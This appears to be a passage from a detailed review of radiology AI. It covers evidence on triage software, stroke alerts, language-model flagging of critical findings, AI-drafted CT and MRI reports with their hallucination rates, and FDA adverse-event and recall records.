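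That agreement depends on the number of radiologists, which the time stamps do not show and the department estimated at three or four. With three, the model's prediction fits the measured saving of 22 minutes in working hours, but with four it predicts a saving close to zero. The study therefore gives good support to the general argument that flags save time when the queue is busy, but weaker support to QuCAD's figure for a given hospital.

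Other changes at the hospital may also have contributed. The period with the software ran from about December 2019 to April 2022, which included the pandemic, when scan numbers and staffing both changed. The result outside working hours makes this explanation somewhat less likely, since a general speed-up would probably have shown there too.

Thompson and colleagues summarise other studies of PE turnaround, whose results differ. One group measured a statistically significant saving of 12 minutes, while two others found savings of 7 and 8 minutes that could have been due to chance. These results could all be right if some departments were busier than others.

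The largest improvement was for clots on scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons. Topff and colleagues saw the median turnaround fall from 7,772 minutes, more than five days, to 148 minutes. But Savage and colleagues found no significant change for the same kind of clot at another centre. Triage software is promising for routine scans only if those scans would otherwise go unread for days.

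### Two studies without a gain

Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* describes another study Savage led, on brain bleeding, at the University of Alabama at Birmingham. The researchers planned the comparison in advance, which is rarer in this field than searching old records. Radiologists read head CTs without Aidoc's software in May and June 2021 and with it from September to December. About a fifth of the 9,954 scans showed a bleed.

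The radiologists' accuracy was 99.5% without the software and 99.2% with it, not a significant difference. Their specificity fell from 99.8% to 99.3%, or about five more false reports of a bleed per 1,000 scans without a bleed. For scans that showed a bleed, mean turnaround was 147.1 minutes without the software and 149.9 minutes with it.

Accuracy could hardly improve, because the radiologists were emergency and brain specialists who already caught 98.6% of bleeds. The researchers also blame the way the alert appeared, in a small window outside the worklist. Radiologists had to notice it, find the scan and decide to open it early. Because they could ignore the alert, it was a weaker intervention than the reordered queue in the model.

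Avondo, who replied for Aidoc, objected that the study covered a single centre and that the company had since released a newer version. His best argument was that radiologists usually phone in a bleed at once and finish the report later, so the time to the final report can stay the same even if the emergency doctor hears sooner. The mean time to the final report was almost two and a half hours, and much of that may well have come after the phone call. But this doesn't show whether the calls came any earlier, which a company that claims they do could measure.

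His statement also says that the software's primary role is to catch missed cases and, later, that its primary goal is faster treatment. The Alabama study looked for a version of each benefit and did not find either.

A Yale study also looked at treatment and recovery. Michelle Li presented it at a radiology conference in April 2026, and AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026) gives the results. Her team compared emergency patients with serious PE from 2017 to 2019, before the hospital had AI triage, with similar patients from 2020 to 2022, for a total of 484 patients.

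Turnaround averaged just over an hour both before and after the software was introduced. The time to blood-thinning drugs did not differ significantly (p = 0.07), nor did the time to clot-dissolving drugs or clot removal (p = 0.08). The average hospital stay was 5.9 days before the software and 6.1 days after. The team's own unvalidated score of later breathing problems also did not differ significantly.

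The study had 484 patients, so it could have missed a modest effect. Nobody in either group died, which is surprising for clots this serious and may mean that the sickest patients were not in the sample.

The comparison between shifts is more informative because the gap in report times was far larger than any triage product has produced for emergency PE scans. Reports took about half an hour by day and two hours by night, yet the scores were about the same. Li concluded that report speed probably doesn't limit recovery. That seems plausible for PE, because a doctor who strongly suspects a clot can start blood thinners before the scan. Li expects more benefit where reports are already slow, such as in outpatient clinics and hospitals with few staff.

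### Stroke alerts and the time to treatment

Faster detection should be most likely to help in strokes caused by a blocked artery, because the stroke team can't decide on clot removal without the scan, and brain tissue dies while they wait. Sending an alert to the team's phones also avoids the radiology queue.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial at four comprehensive stroke centres in the Houston area, reported by Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*. The centres switched the software on at different dates, in random order. From then on, doctors and radiologists received a phone alert about a suspected large vessel occlusion within minutes of the scan. The trial included 243 patients who came through the emergency department and had their clot removed, 140 before the switch and 103 after.

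Before the software was introduced, the median time from arrival to the start of the procedure was 100 minutes. The alerts cut it by an estimated 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). Of that saving, 9.8 minutes came after the scan began, as one would expect if the alerts were the cause. The time to clot-dissolving drugs did not change, which also makes sense because doctors can give those drugs after a plain head CT, without knowing which artery is blocked.

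**Patient outcomes.** Hospital stays were no shorter with the software. The odds of living independently after 90 days were 1.3 times as high, but the confidence interval runs from 0.42 to 4.0, so the true effect could be anything from a serious harm to a large benefit. The trial was probably too small to settle this. If saving 11 minutes raised the share of patients who recover their independence from 40% to 42%, a simple trial would need about 9,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

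The trial also left out patients who arrived from other hospitals. These patients may benefit more from the alerts, because the first hospital has to recognise the blockage, find a centre that will take the patient and arrange an ambulance.

An evaluation of Brainomix in England, by Nagaratnam and colleagues, covers transfers from smaller hospitals to larger centres. The share of stroke patients who had a clot removed rose from 2.3% to 4.6% in the 26 hospitals they followed, and from 1.6% to 2.6% in the country's other hospitals. At the smaller hospitals, transferred patients whose scans staff had viewed with the software left about an hour sooner than other transferred patients.

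These gains are bigger than Houston's but harder to attribute to the software, because England was expanding its clot-removal services during those years and more than half of the comparison hospitals had also bought AI stroke software by early 2023. The comparison between patients is also limited, because a stroke team is more likely to open the software for someone who already looks like a candidate for clot removal, and would hurry to transfer that patient anyway.

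A higher rate of clot removal should mean less disability, since trials of the procedure have shown a large benefit, but this improvement is inferred rather than measured. In December 2022, the UK government announced early results for the same software that included recovery. It said that patients were treated more than an hour sooner and that the share who recovered with little or no disability tripled from 16% to 48%. The faster treatment is unlikely to explain all of that increase, and the two groups of patients probably differed in other ways, such as how many of them could get the procedure at all.

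### Alerts from the finished report

A delay can also begin after the radiologist signs the report, if the treating doctor doesn't read it. Language models can search the text of finished reports for critical findings and alert someone. These alerts can catch a result that nobody has acted on, but they don't shorten the wait for a radiologist.

Talati and colleagues tested this with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Carey describes the design in *General-purpose LLMs can be used to track true critical findings*. Talati's team took 252 reports on intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, just over half of them on CT scans and 9% on MRI. They used 50 to refine the model's instructions, kept 77 as a pool of worked examples and tested it on the remaining 125.

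The model had to sort critical findings into three groups: new or worsening, already known and stable or improving, and uncertain. This matters because intensive-care reports mention the same bleed day after day. A simple search for the word "haemorrhage" would trigger an alert each time, and would also flag reports containing "no haemorrhage".

For new or worsening findings in text, GPT-4 had a precision (positive predictive value) of 90.1% and a recall (sensitivity) of 86.9%. At those rates, about one alert in ten would be wrong, and the model would miss about one critical finding in eight. On 180 chest X-ray reports from Stanford, precision fell to 82.6% and recall rose to 98.3%. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, had a precision of 75.6% on the first set and did far worse at recognising findings that were already known.

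According to Imaging Technology News' *Report Shows GPT-4 Can Detect, Classify Critical Findings in Radiology Reports* (2025), GPT-4 did best with five fixed examples in its prompt, and the researchers want it refined further before clinical use. Newer models would probably score higher. Precision should still be lower across all of a hospital's radiology reports than on those from intensive care, because critical findings are rarer overall. Flags are less reliable in outpatient clinics for the same reason. The intensive-care reports also came from a single hospital and date from 2001 to 2012.

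Other systems look for findings that are less urgent but easy to lose track of, such as a lung nodule that needs another scan in six months. Northwestern Medicine in Chicago has run one since December 2020. Within three minutes of a radiologist signing a report, the system searches the text for recommended follow-ups, adds any it finds to the patient's record and alerts the doctor who ordered the scan, according to Radiology Business. It screened more than 570,000 imaging studies in 13 months.

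At Parkland, a public hospital system in Dallas, Treacher and colleagues compared a language model with the existing manual process on 10,000 reports. Morton reports in *AI accurately flags follow-up imaging recommendations* that the model found 6.18 times as many patients who needed follow-up imaging and was 98.7% accurate. RT Medical, a company that sells radiology software, gives the counts as 513 cases for the model and 83 for the manual process. At Parkland's volume of 500,000 studies a year, the model would find about 21,500 additional patients annually.

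The ratio is more impressive than the 98.7% accuracy. Only about 5% of the reports contained a case, so a program that never flagged anything would be about 95% accurate. An accuracy of 98.7% means 130 errors in 10,000 reports, which is a fair number when only about 500 of those reports contain a case. The ratio is high largely because the manual process found only about one case in six.

People also disagree about what counts as a recommendation. In *Identifying Imaging Follow-Up in Radiology Reports* (2025), agreement between human annotators was 0.846 on F1, a score that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4o scored 0.832. With refined instructions, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.828, and a hospital can run this open model on its own computers instead of sending reports to an outside company. Two older statistical methods scored about 0.78.

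A patient benefits from a recommended follow-up scan only if someone books it and the patient turns up. The RSNA Daily Bulletin (2022) describes a Radiology Partners programme in which patients completed 43% of recommended follow-up scans at the start and 91% a year later. The programme combined AI with care navigators, staff who help patients get these scans. It had no comparison group, so the navigators may account for most of the improvement.

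## How good are AI-drafted reports of CT and MRI scans?

Most studies that measured reporting time for CT or MRI found that AI drafts shortened it, but there is much less evidence that the drafts are accurate. In a broad comparison of research models, most wrote CT drafts with more significant errors than a fixed text that calls every scan normal. In November 2026, Mosaic Clinical Technologies announced far better results from its own study of models that are still investigational, but it gave no error rate for CT.

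### Two ways to write a draft

a2z-Drafter starts from a fixed list. The software checks a CT scan for each of 182 findings, much as a triage product checks for one, and passes on those it detects. For some findings it adds attributes, according to a2z Radiology AI. The hospital's reporting system can then turn the list into draft text. If a scan shows a stone blocking the left ureter, for example, the list might contain "obstructing ureteral stone", "left" and "6 mm", and the reporting system could put these into a stock sentence.

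Stock sentences add nothing to the list of findings. A language model would write more naturally, but it can introduce errors even when every finding is correct. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), a language model rearranged finished reports into templates. Residents found that 6 of 407 CT reports (1.5%) contained statements with no basis in the original. Among the 50 CT reports with the lowest similarity scores, the main problem was lost content in 32 and wrong or misplaced content in 13.

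Cognita's models write free text. Mosaic Clinical Technologies, which owns Cognita, says the models analyse the whole exam together with the previous exam and the clinical context, then write observations that the radiologist can confirm, edit or reject.

*NV-Reason-CT* (2026) describes the design of an Nvidia research model that also writes free text. The program first converts a CT scan of the chest or abdomen into a block of points 2 mm apart, about 38 cm on each side. A visual encoder divides the block into 13,824 cubes, each 16 mm wide, and describes each cube with a list of numbers. A second component converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words and keeps track of each cube's position. The language model then writes the report one word or part of a word at a time, based on the images, the instruction and the text it has already written.

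So a phrase can end up in a draft because it was common in the training reports, even if nothing on the scan supports it. In the final training stage, Nvidia rewards the model for naming the right findings in a separate list, and for the layout and length of its report. None of the reward depends on whether the report's sentences are correct, so a report that put a tumour in the wrong kidney could still earn the full reward.

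To describe a change since an earlier scan, a model needs information about both scans. Neuro-VL, the brain model in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, encodes the two exams separately and passes both to its language model. Huang (2025) describes a Northwestern University X-ray system in which a program uses a database to fill in the name of the last comparable exam and the time since then, or "None", before the model starts writing, so the model doesn't have to produce these details.

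### How the drafts go wrong

The two designs are open to the same kinds of error, but in different ways:

| Error | Fixed list | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Certain for anything not on the list | Possible for any finding |
| Invented finding | Only findings on the list | Almost anything, including past surgery |
| Wrong side | A wrong attribute | One wrong word |
| Wrong severity or size | A wrong or missing attribute | A wrong or missing description |
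| False statement about an earlier scan | Only if the software compares scans | Possible even without an earlier scan |

An omission from a fixed list is more dangerous if the reporting system fills the rest of the template with normal statements, because the draft then describes a missed kidney tumour as "kidneys normal". However, evaluators can test each item on the list separately, as they do with triage software. A free-text model can describe rare abnormalities that a fixed list leaves out, but evaluators cannot anticipate every false statement it might make.

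*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) defines a hallucination as a coherent output that neither the image nor the patient's clinical context supports. Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) give an example in *RadMatch*. Merlin, an abdominal CT model whose first author now runs Cognita, reported a previous hysterectomy in 84% of the test scans, including 86% of those whose original report described a prostate.

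Invented findings are harder to notice when they are more plausible. CT-CHAT, a chest CT model, reported atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue) in 57% of the scans where the radiologist had reported it and in 49% of those where the radiologist had not. Seeing atelectasis in the draft would therefore barely help a radiologist judge whether it was present. *NeuroVLM-Bench* (2026) cites a more direct test, in which researchers digitally removed lesions from brain scans and models still gave the original diagnosis.

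The patient's history can help a model or mislead it. In an example from *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the company's model and two general-purpose models all recognised cancer that had spread to both lungs when the prompt included the history. The Michigan team behind Neuro-VL tested what happens when the prompt contains a false assumption. They used 320 brain exams that radiologists had reported as normal and measured how often each model avoided inventing a significant abnormality:

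| Request | Neuro-VL | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| Assumes an abnormality | 95.6% | 64.1% |
| Assumes an abnormality and names its location | 97.3% | 51.4% |

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, did no better when there was a real lesion but the prompt named the wrong disease. Its interpretation matched the true diagnosis in 44.5% of those tests, compared with 99.6% when the prompt was correct. Neuro-VL's score fell only from 95.1% to 90.2%, probably because its developers had trained it to correct false assumptions. This matters because scan requests often name a suspected disease, and the suspicion is often wrong.

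Comparisons with earlier scans remain difficult even for Neuro-VL. It correctly answered 87.5% of multiple-choice questions about changes between two scans. Its measurements of brain tumours were off by an average of 7 to 9 mm in each dimension, so its drafts would not reliably show a tumour growing by 5 mm between scans. Early versions also described types of MRI image they had not received, so the developers trained the model to begin by stating which images it had.

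### Why matching words can hide a dangerous error

Developers often evaluate drafts automatically by comparing them with the radiologist's report. The simplest scores count shared words. Suppose the radiologist wrote "There is acute haemorrhage in the left frontal lobe" and the draft reads "There is no acute haemorrhage in the left frontal lobe". All nine of the radiologist's words appear in the draft, and they make up nine of its ten words. The F1 score, which combines these two proportions, is 0.95, although the draft wrongly rules out a bleed in the brain. "Fresh bleed, left frontal" would be correct but score only 0.31.

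Newer methods use a language model to compare meaning. Corbière and colleagues, who work mainly at Raidium, a Paris company that develops radiology AI, use a language model to split both reports into single findings and match those about the same abnormality. The system then grades each difference, counting a missed, contradicted or unsupported finding as a significant error if it is urgent or needs follow-up. In the example above, the method would match the two sentences and record that the draft had reversed the finding.

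Three radiologists checked the system's decisions on 60 exams and confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted. They agreed less often with its severity ratings. Of the 100 errors it had rated significant, they gave only 75 the same rating.

Radiologists also disagree about how many errors in a report are significant. Corbière and colleagues planted errors in CT reports and had two radiologists read each one. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the radiologists' agreement was 0.69 on the number of errors but only 0.40 on the number of significant errors. They rated 29% of the errors they found as significant, although the researchers had intended every planted error to be significant. A published rate of "clinically significant errors" therefore depends heavily on who did the rating, and two studies can't be compared on that figure alone.

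### Most CT models lose to a normal template

Corbière and colleagues used their method to compare 13 CT models with a template that states only normal findings. Radiologists often start from such a template, so a draft with more errors than the template may be a worse starting point. In 38 of 41 tests across four datasets, the model's drafts had significantly more errors that mattered than the template did. Only two models beat the template, both on the same set of chest CTs, and none did on abdominal CTs.

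The template omits every abnormality and adds no false ones. On Merlin's abdominal scans, it averaged 5.34 significant errors per report. Outside the chest dataset where two models beat the template, no model correctly conveyed more than a quarter of the significant findings. At that rate, a model would remove about 1.3 of the template's 5.34 errors, so it would have to add fewer than 1.3 unsupported findings per report to beat the template. Across all the CT tests, models added between 0.4 and 3.2 unsupported findings per report.

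Some of those unsupported findings may be real abnormalities that the radiologist left out, but this probably doesn't explain the overall result, at least on two of the datasets. On those, 43% to 69% of the unsupported findings would have to be correct or harmless for even the most favourable model to match the template.

The models were particularly weak at reporting the size of findings. NV-Reason-CT matched 1,852 findings to measured findings in the abdominal reports but gave a measurement for only 13 of them. The model that gave the most sizes got 58% of them right. A radiologist using these drafts would still have to measure nearly everything.

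The results are weak evidence about a2z-Drafter or Cognita's current models, because these companies have larger collections of scans and their products may be far better than the research models. But the results show that a fluent CT report can be worse than no draft at all, and a company that claims its product avoids this problem needs to publish comparable figures.

There is less evidence on MRI reports. On a mix of CT and MRI exams, Neuro-VL's reports beat GPT-5.4's 2.4 times as often as they lost, but a language model judged them, and beating another model doesn't show that the error rate is acceptable. NeuroVFM, another brain-imaging model, also outperformed general-purpose models. Its errors came from missed findings, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (2026).

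*The Diagnosis a Reporter Leaves Unspoken* (2026) counts critical errors in drafts on nine brain tumour cases. The researchers' own system made none, while every other system made critical errors in four to eight of the nine. Nine cases are too few to rule out a true error rate of about one in three for the researchers' system. The two neurologists, who rated the reports independently, gave identical answers on all 255 scores, every critical error and every choice of report. Such complete agreement is hard to believe on judgements like these, so the result needs repeating with other readers.

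### Mosaic's study of 237,905 exams

Mosaic's study is much larger. Its researchers ran the models on 237,905 exams, including 71,707 CT scans, that radiologists had already reported without AI. They compared each draft with the original report for 50 conditions, 35 of them on CT. Panels of US board-certified radiologists then reviewed a large random sample of cases in which the draft, the original report or both mentioned a condition. The reviewers did not know which source had mentioned the condition.

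The main result is the enhanced detection rate, which measures the additional findings that the models identified and the panels confirmed. On CT it averaged 40.9% and ranged from 5.2% to 109.6% depending on the condition. It was 40.6% for free air in the abdomen, which is often a sign of a perforated bowel. Mosaic presumably divides the additional findings by the number radiologists had reported, since the rate can exceed 100%.

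However, this rate does not show how many of the radiologists' findings the model missed. Suppose radiologists reported 100 genuine cases of a condition, and two models each found 41 more:

| | Radiologists | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found among the radiologists' 100 cases | 100 | 95 | 40 |
| Additional confirmed cases | – | 41 | 41 |
| Share of all 141 known cases found | 71% | 96% | 57% |
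| Enhanced detection rate | – | 41% | 41% |

Model A would be excellent at reading scans, while model B would miss more cases than the radiologists. Either could help a radiologist who still read every scan as carefully as before, but one who relied on model B's draft could miss cases he or she would otherwise have found. The panels reviewed cases that only the radiologist had reported, so Mosaic should be able to calculate how many cases the models missed, but its announcement does not include the figure.

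The rate also leaves out false findings, so it would be the same whether a model got 41 right out of 50 additional cases it suggested or out of 400. It doesn't cover abnormalities that both the model and the radiologist missed, because the panels reviewed only cases that at least one of them had mentioned.

It is also unclear how many of the additional findings mattered, because Mosaic describes the CT conditions as broadly defined and does not say how many of the findings would have changed a patient's treatment. Taken literally, the figure for free air means that radiologists had reported only 71% of the confirmed cases, which is surprisingly low for a possible surgical emergency. Some of the unreported cases may have been harmless air left after a recent operation, which the radiologist saw no reason to mention.

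The panels also found clinically significant errors in 3.7% of drafts for musculoskeletal and abdominal X-rays, compared with 6.5% of the original reports. On chest X-rays, 91.2% of drafts and 83.0% of original reports were free of errors. For CT, Mosaic says only that the drafts' rate of significant errors was "comparable to or lower than" that of the radiologists. The panels seem to have used a strict standard, at least for chest X-rays, where they found some error in 17% of the radiologists' reports, while *RADAR* (2026) puts discrepancies at about 3–5% of routine radiology interpretations.

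All these ratings concern drafts that no radiologist had edited. Mosaic also measured speed in live use, and reports that radiologists became 27% more efficient on CT than before the drafts. That average covers only radiologists who had read at least 50 drafted exams, so it may exclude some who found the drafts unhelpful and stopped using them early. Many of the company's radiologists also moved to new dictation software from 2025 onwards, which may account for some of the gain. Mosaic calls the early quality results from live use encouraging but gives no figures.

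Even a large study can miss rare failures. If a condition appears in one exam in 1,000, a test on 300 exams has about a 74% chance of containing no case. The FDA has given Cognita Imaging a $1.29 million contract to develop a way to evaluate reports on about a million exams. Several language models will compare the AI's reports with radiologists' reports, and radiologists will review the important disagreements. Using several models should reduce the influence of any one model's errors, but it won't help with errors they all make. Cognita has an interest in the outcome because it hopes to get models of this kind authorised.

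### What happens when radiologists use the drafts

The largest CT study outside these companies comes from Northwestern. *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (Carey, 2025) describes an analysis of 52,230 CT scans, mainly of the brain, abdomen and chest. From January to April 2025, radiologists could choose to edit an AI draft. Reports with AI took an estimated 5.7 minutes less, or nearly a quarter less time, than a sample of earlier reports by the same radiologists.

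The researchers found no difference in the share of reports that later needed an addendum (a correction or addition to a signed report). This is mildly reassuring, but a radiologist adds a correction only when somebody notices the error. Radiologists may also have used the drafts mostly for simple scans, which would make both the time saving and the addendum rate look better.

*AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation* reports that a neuroradiologist with 25 years' experience needed 42.9 minutes for 30 cases without AI and 27.9 minutes with it. Even the slower time is under a minute and a half per case, so the timing probably doesn't include a full reading of each scan.

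In *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) concluded that reporting with AI can take longer at first and may become more efficient once radiologists know the system. They studied software for lung nodules rather than complete report drafts.

Few studies have measured radiologists' accuracy with CT drafts. In a pilot study, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), three radiologists reported 20 chest CTs, starting from either a standard template or a simulated AI draft. Half of the drafts contained one to three planted errors. Average reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds with the AI drafts, and the researchers found no loss of accuracy. With so few scans and readers, they could easily have missed a moderate increase in errors.

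a2z's own study tested an earlier system that covered 63 findings. Rajpurkar, Jindal and colleagues (2025), in *First Evaluation of AI-Assisted Preliminary Report Drafting in Abdomen–Pelvis CT*, had seven radiologists each read 50 scans, switching between AI drafts and ordinary reporting every five cases. When the other readers' consensus was that an acute condition was present, radiologists agreed in 86% of cases with the draft and 63% without it. They also felt more confident and found the work less demanding.

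But the other readers' reports served as the correct answer, and some of those readers had probably seen the same AI draft, so agreement could rise without accuracy improving.

Larger studies of accuracy exist only for chest X-rays. The systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes one in which readers found false findings in 11.3% of their ratings of AI reports and 9.7% of their ratings of radiologists' reports. They found missed findings in 18.5% and 17.8%, respectively. In another study, from *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, AI drafts cut reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and raised radiologists' sensitivity for several findings. The corresponding author worked for the model's developer.

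These results probably make CT drafts look better than they are. In the comparison by Corbière and colleagues, the best chest X-ray models conveyed 49% to 60% of the significant findings on two datasets, while no CT model exceeded 38%. Checking a CT draft also takes longer than checking an X-ray draft. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, the median time to report a normal chest X-ray fell from two minutes to 12 seconds with AI, which is too little time for anyone to look through a CT scan.

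A trial of AI-drafted chest CT reports, described in Syfrah's *Evaluating a Text-Prompt AI Assistant for Chest CT Scans (AI-REPORT Study)*, could supply some of the missing evidence. It grades corrections to the drafts from level 1, a minimal change, to level 5, a change that prevents inappropriate or delayed treatment. The number of level 5 corrections would show how often a radiologist had to correct a dangerous draft.

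## What failures have been reported in practice?

On 11 April 2022 the FDA warned US health care providers that using triage software for LVO, a blocked main brain artery, outside its intended purpose could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death. Information from real-world use had suggested that some providers might not know what that purpose was. The FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022) describes no individual case and gives no numbers, but it explains specifically how a patient could be harmed.

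The FDA advises that the triage software cannot rule out a blocked artery, and that an imaging physician has to read every scan, flagged or not. A doctor who sees no flag may still conclude that no artery is blocked. The risk is probably greatest at night in a small hospital, where a stroke doctor has become used to hearing about blocked arteries by phone alert. If no alert comes, the doctor may act before the radiologist's report arrives.

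The software may also miss a blockage because it was not designed to check that artery. According to Viz.ai's *Indications for use*, Viz LVO covers the end of the internal carotid artery, which supplies the front of the brain, and the first segment of the middle cerebral artery, which branches off it. Rapid LVO, which the FDA cleared seven weeks after the letter, covers the same two arteries, according to Innolitics' *Rapid LVO*. A clot in the basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem, can be fatal but is outside both products' intended use, so the stroke team cannot rule one out from the absence of an alert, even when the software works as designed.

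The FDA advised providers to check the labelling or ask the manufacturer which arteries a product covers, and to report any suspected harm. In July 2023 it updated its letter with a study by Kunst and colleagues on the real-world performance of LVO triage algorithms, but did not change its advice. Such studies matter because, as the FDA explained in the original letter, performance in clinical practice may not match the data that companies submit before sale.

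### How a failure reaches the public record

The FDA collects reports of harm and malfunction in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to. They must also report any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). Events that result from poor design, unclear labelling or user error can all be reportable.

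Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries too, but they need not report a malfunction that hurt nobody. Individual doctors and patients have no duty to report, though the FDA invites reports from them through its MedWatch programme.

A report shows that someone suspected a device of causing harm, but it doesn't show that the device did. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two of them each recorded the death of someone who used a home glucose meter. In one case, the family later made clear that the death was unrelated to the meter. In the other, the patient had many health problems and there was no evidence that the meter was responsible.

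Reports also omit much of what an investigator would want to know. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and almost a third had no date. Location is important for triage software because a missed flag may delay the reading of a scan by days in an outpatient clinic, but makes little difference in a department that reads every scan within minutes.

Recalls are recorded separately. In a recall, a company removes or corrects a product that the FDA considers to be in violation of its rules (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025, *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*). Companies nearly always start recalls themselves, and the FDA rarely orders one. For software, the correction may be just a new version or a warning to users, so a hospital can keep using a "recalled" product throughout.

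### Counts for AI devices of every kind

Researchers have counted these reports and recalls several times, but always for AI devices as a whole. The recall study covering the most devices is *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) summarises an earlier analysis of MAUDE reports from 2015 to 2021.

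| Source | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin | 266 reports | 16% described harm, 4% a near miss |
| Babic and colleagues | 943 reports on 823 devices | 857 malfunctions, 84 injuries, 2 deaths |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 devices cleared by July 2023 | 40 devices recalled, 113 times in all |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 devices authorised by March 2024 | 162 recalls |
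| Ren and colleagues | 903 devices authorised by August 2024 | 43 devices recalled |

The 16% is a share of reports, so it doesn't measure how often AI devices harm patients. Most of the 266 reports had little to do with AI. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of them, and many described mechanical faults, such as an arm that moved when it shouldn't have. Of the 43 reports of harm, 23 involved extra X-ray exposure, typically because a scan failed and staff had to repeat it.

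The 943 reports are similarly concentrated, with 594 involving just two products, a laboratory instrument that identifies microbes and the glucose meter. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products are bad, since their makers may be diligent about reporting. Some of the glucose meter's reported "malfunctions" were user errors, including one case of expired test strips.

Recalls also mix software with hardware. Lin and colleagues' list includes a device that a faulty lock stopped from scanning, and another noisy enough to risk the patient's hearing. Ren and colleagues found that companies recalled 29 of the 239 devices that combine software with hardware (12.1%), but only 14 of the 664 software-only devices (2.1%). The lower rate is the better guide to triage products because they are software only.

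Software is the most common reason companies recall AI devices. Lin and colleagues attribute 85 of the 113 recalls to it. Chen and colleagues use the causes in FDA records, which come mainly from the manufacturers, and find a software cause for 75 of 162 recalls (46%), compared with 9% for 510(k)-cleared devices in general. Nearly all of the 75 are labeled "software design", a category too broad to distinguish a neural network that gives wrong answers from an ordinary program that loses a file. In another 37 recalls, the company was still investigating the cause.

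Ren and colleagues found reports or European safety notices about problems with how people used 31 devices, 12 of which companies had recalled. They conclude that usage problems were the most common trigger for recalls, but their data don't establish this. The usage label comes from the reports and notices, so the recall itself may have had another cause. In the data from Chen and colleagues, companies attributed only 2 of 162 recalls to use error. The true share could lie between these two findings, because a confusing screen that misleads doctors can be recorded as either a user's mistake or a design fault.

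The same study offers some support for testing products in clinics before sale. Companies recalled 2.6% of devices that had a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. After adjusting for other features, such as whether the device includes hardware, the researchers estimated that devices with missing information about such a study had 1.39 times the hazard of recall of devices with one. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the association may not be real.

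### Two reports on triage software

The FDA's Total Product Life Cycle (TPLC) database tracks devices by type. Its page for QAS, the product code for most triage products, lists Aidoc, Viz.ai and iSchemaView, which makes the Rapid products, among the manufacturers.

Two of the 943 reports that Babic and colleagues studied carry this code, one classed as a malfunction and the other as an injury. The paper doesn't describe either event or name the products, so readers can't tell whether the software missed a stroke, a server failed or a doctor misread an alert. The researchers counted only reports they could link to a cleared device, so they may have missed others.

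Two is very few for a class of this size. The FDA had issued 85 clearances under the code by mid-2026, according to Innolitics' *QAS · Radiological Computer-Assisted Triage And Notification Software*. At least 20 of them date from 2025 or later, and some are for new versions of older products, but hospitals could probably already choose among dozens of cleared products when the review period ended in 2023.

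By comparison, there are 101 reports, seven of them of injuries, under the product code for HeartFlow's software, which uses a heart CT scan to estimate whether narrowed arteries restrict blood flow. HeartFlow may be more willing to report problems than other companies, but the products also play different roles. HeartFlow's result can help decide whether a patient needs an invasive procedure, and that procedure can then show that the result was wrong. A triage flag only leads a radiologist to read the scan earlier, and the radiologist's reading replaces the software's.

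The misuse was serious enough for the FDA to issue a national warning, but the database meant to detect such problems held almost no record of it. The analysis of 266 reports ran to October 2021, six months before the FDA's letter, and its search for known LVO products found no reports on any of them. Unless several reports arrived in those six months, the FDA must have heard about the misuse in some other way, perhaps from hospitals or manufacturers.

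The recall studies group devices by specialty or cause, or list them anonymously, so recalls of triage software cannot be separated out. If the 2.1% rate for software-only devices applied to the 85 clearances, about two would have led to a recall by now, but that is a guess based on very different products.

### The kinds of failure

There are so few reports on triage software itself that the best way to see what can go wrong is to look at other devices that fail in the same ways and at hospitals' own accounts of triage tools.

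In January 2019, HeartFlow's analysis gave a negative result for a hospital patient who later developed serious chest pain. A further scan showed that the result was wrong, and doctors sent the patient for urgent catheterisation. HeartFlow reported an injury but, after investigating, blamed a human analyst who had worked on the case, according to Babic and colleagues. Lin and colleagues list a recall of an unnamed software product whose low sensitivity delayed diagnosis and treatment. For triage software, the clots and bleeds missed in accuracy studies are far better documented than any case in MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse events involving medical devices.

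The reviews describe no harm from a false flag by triage software. One of the 266 reports involves a person who had a panic attack after a home heart monitor wrongly detected an abnormal rhythm. In radiology, patients rarely learn of a false flag because a radiologist usually dismisses it first. A false LVO alert could do more harm because it may call in a stroke team or start preparations for a transfer.

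The clearest accounts of a triage tool misleading staff are Sammer's anecdotes about children's scans that the software had never analysed. Recalls of other AI devices show that scans can also be lost later in the process. Lin and colleagues mention scans that software lost or sent to multiple patients.

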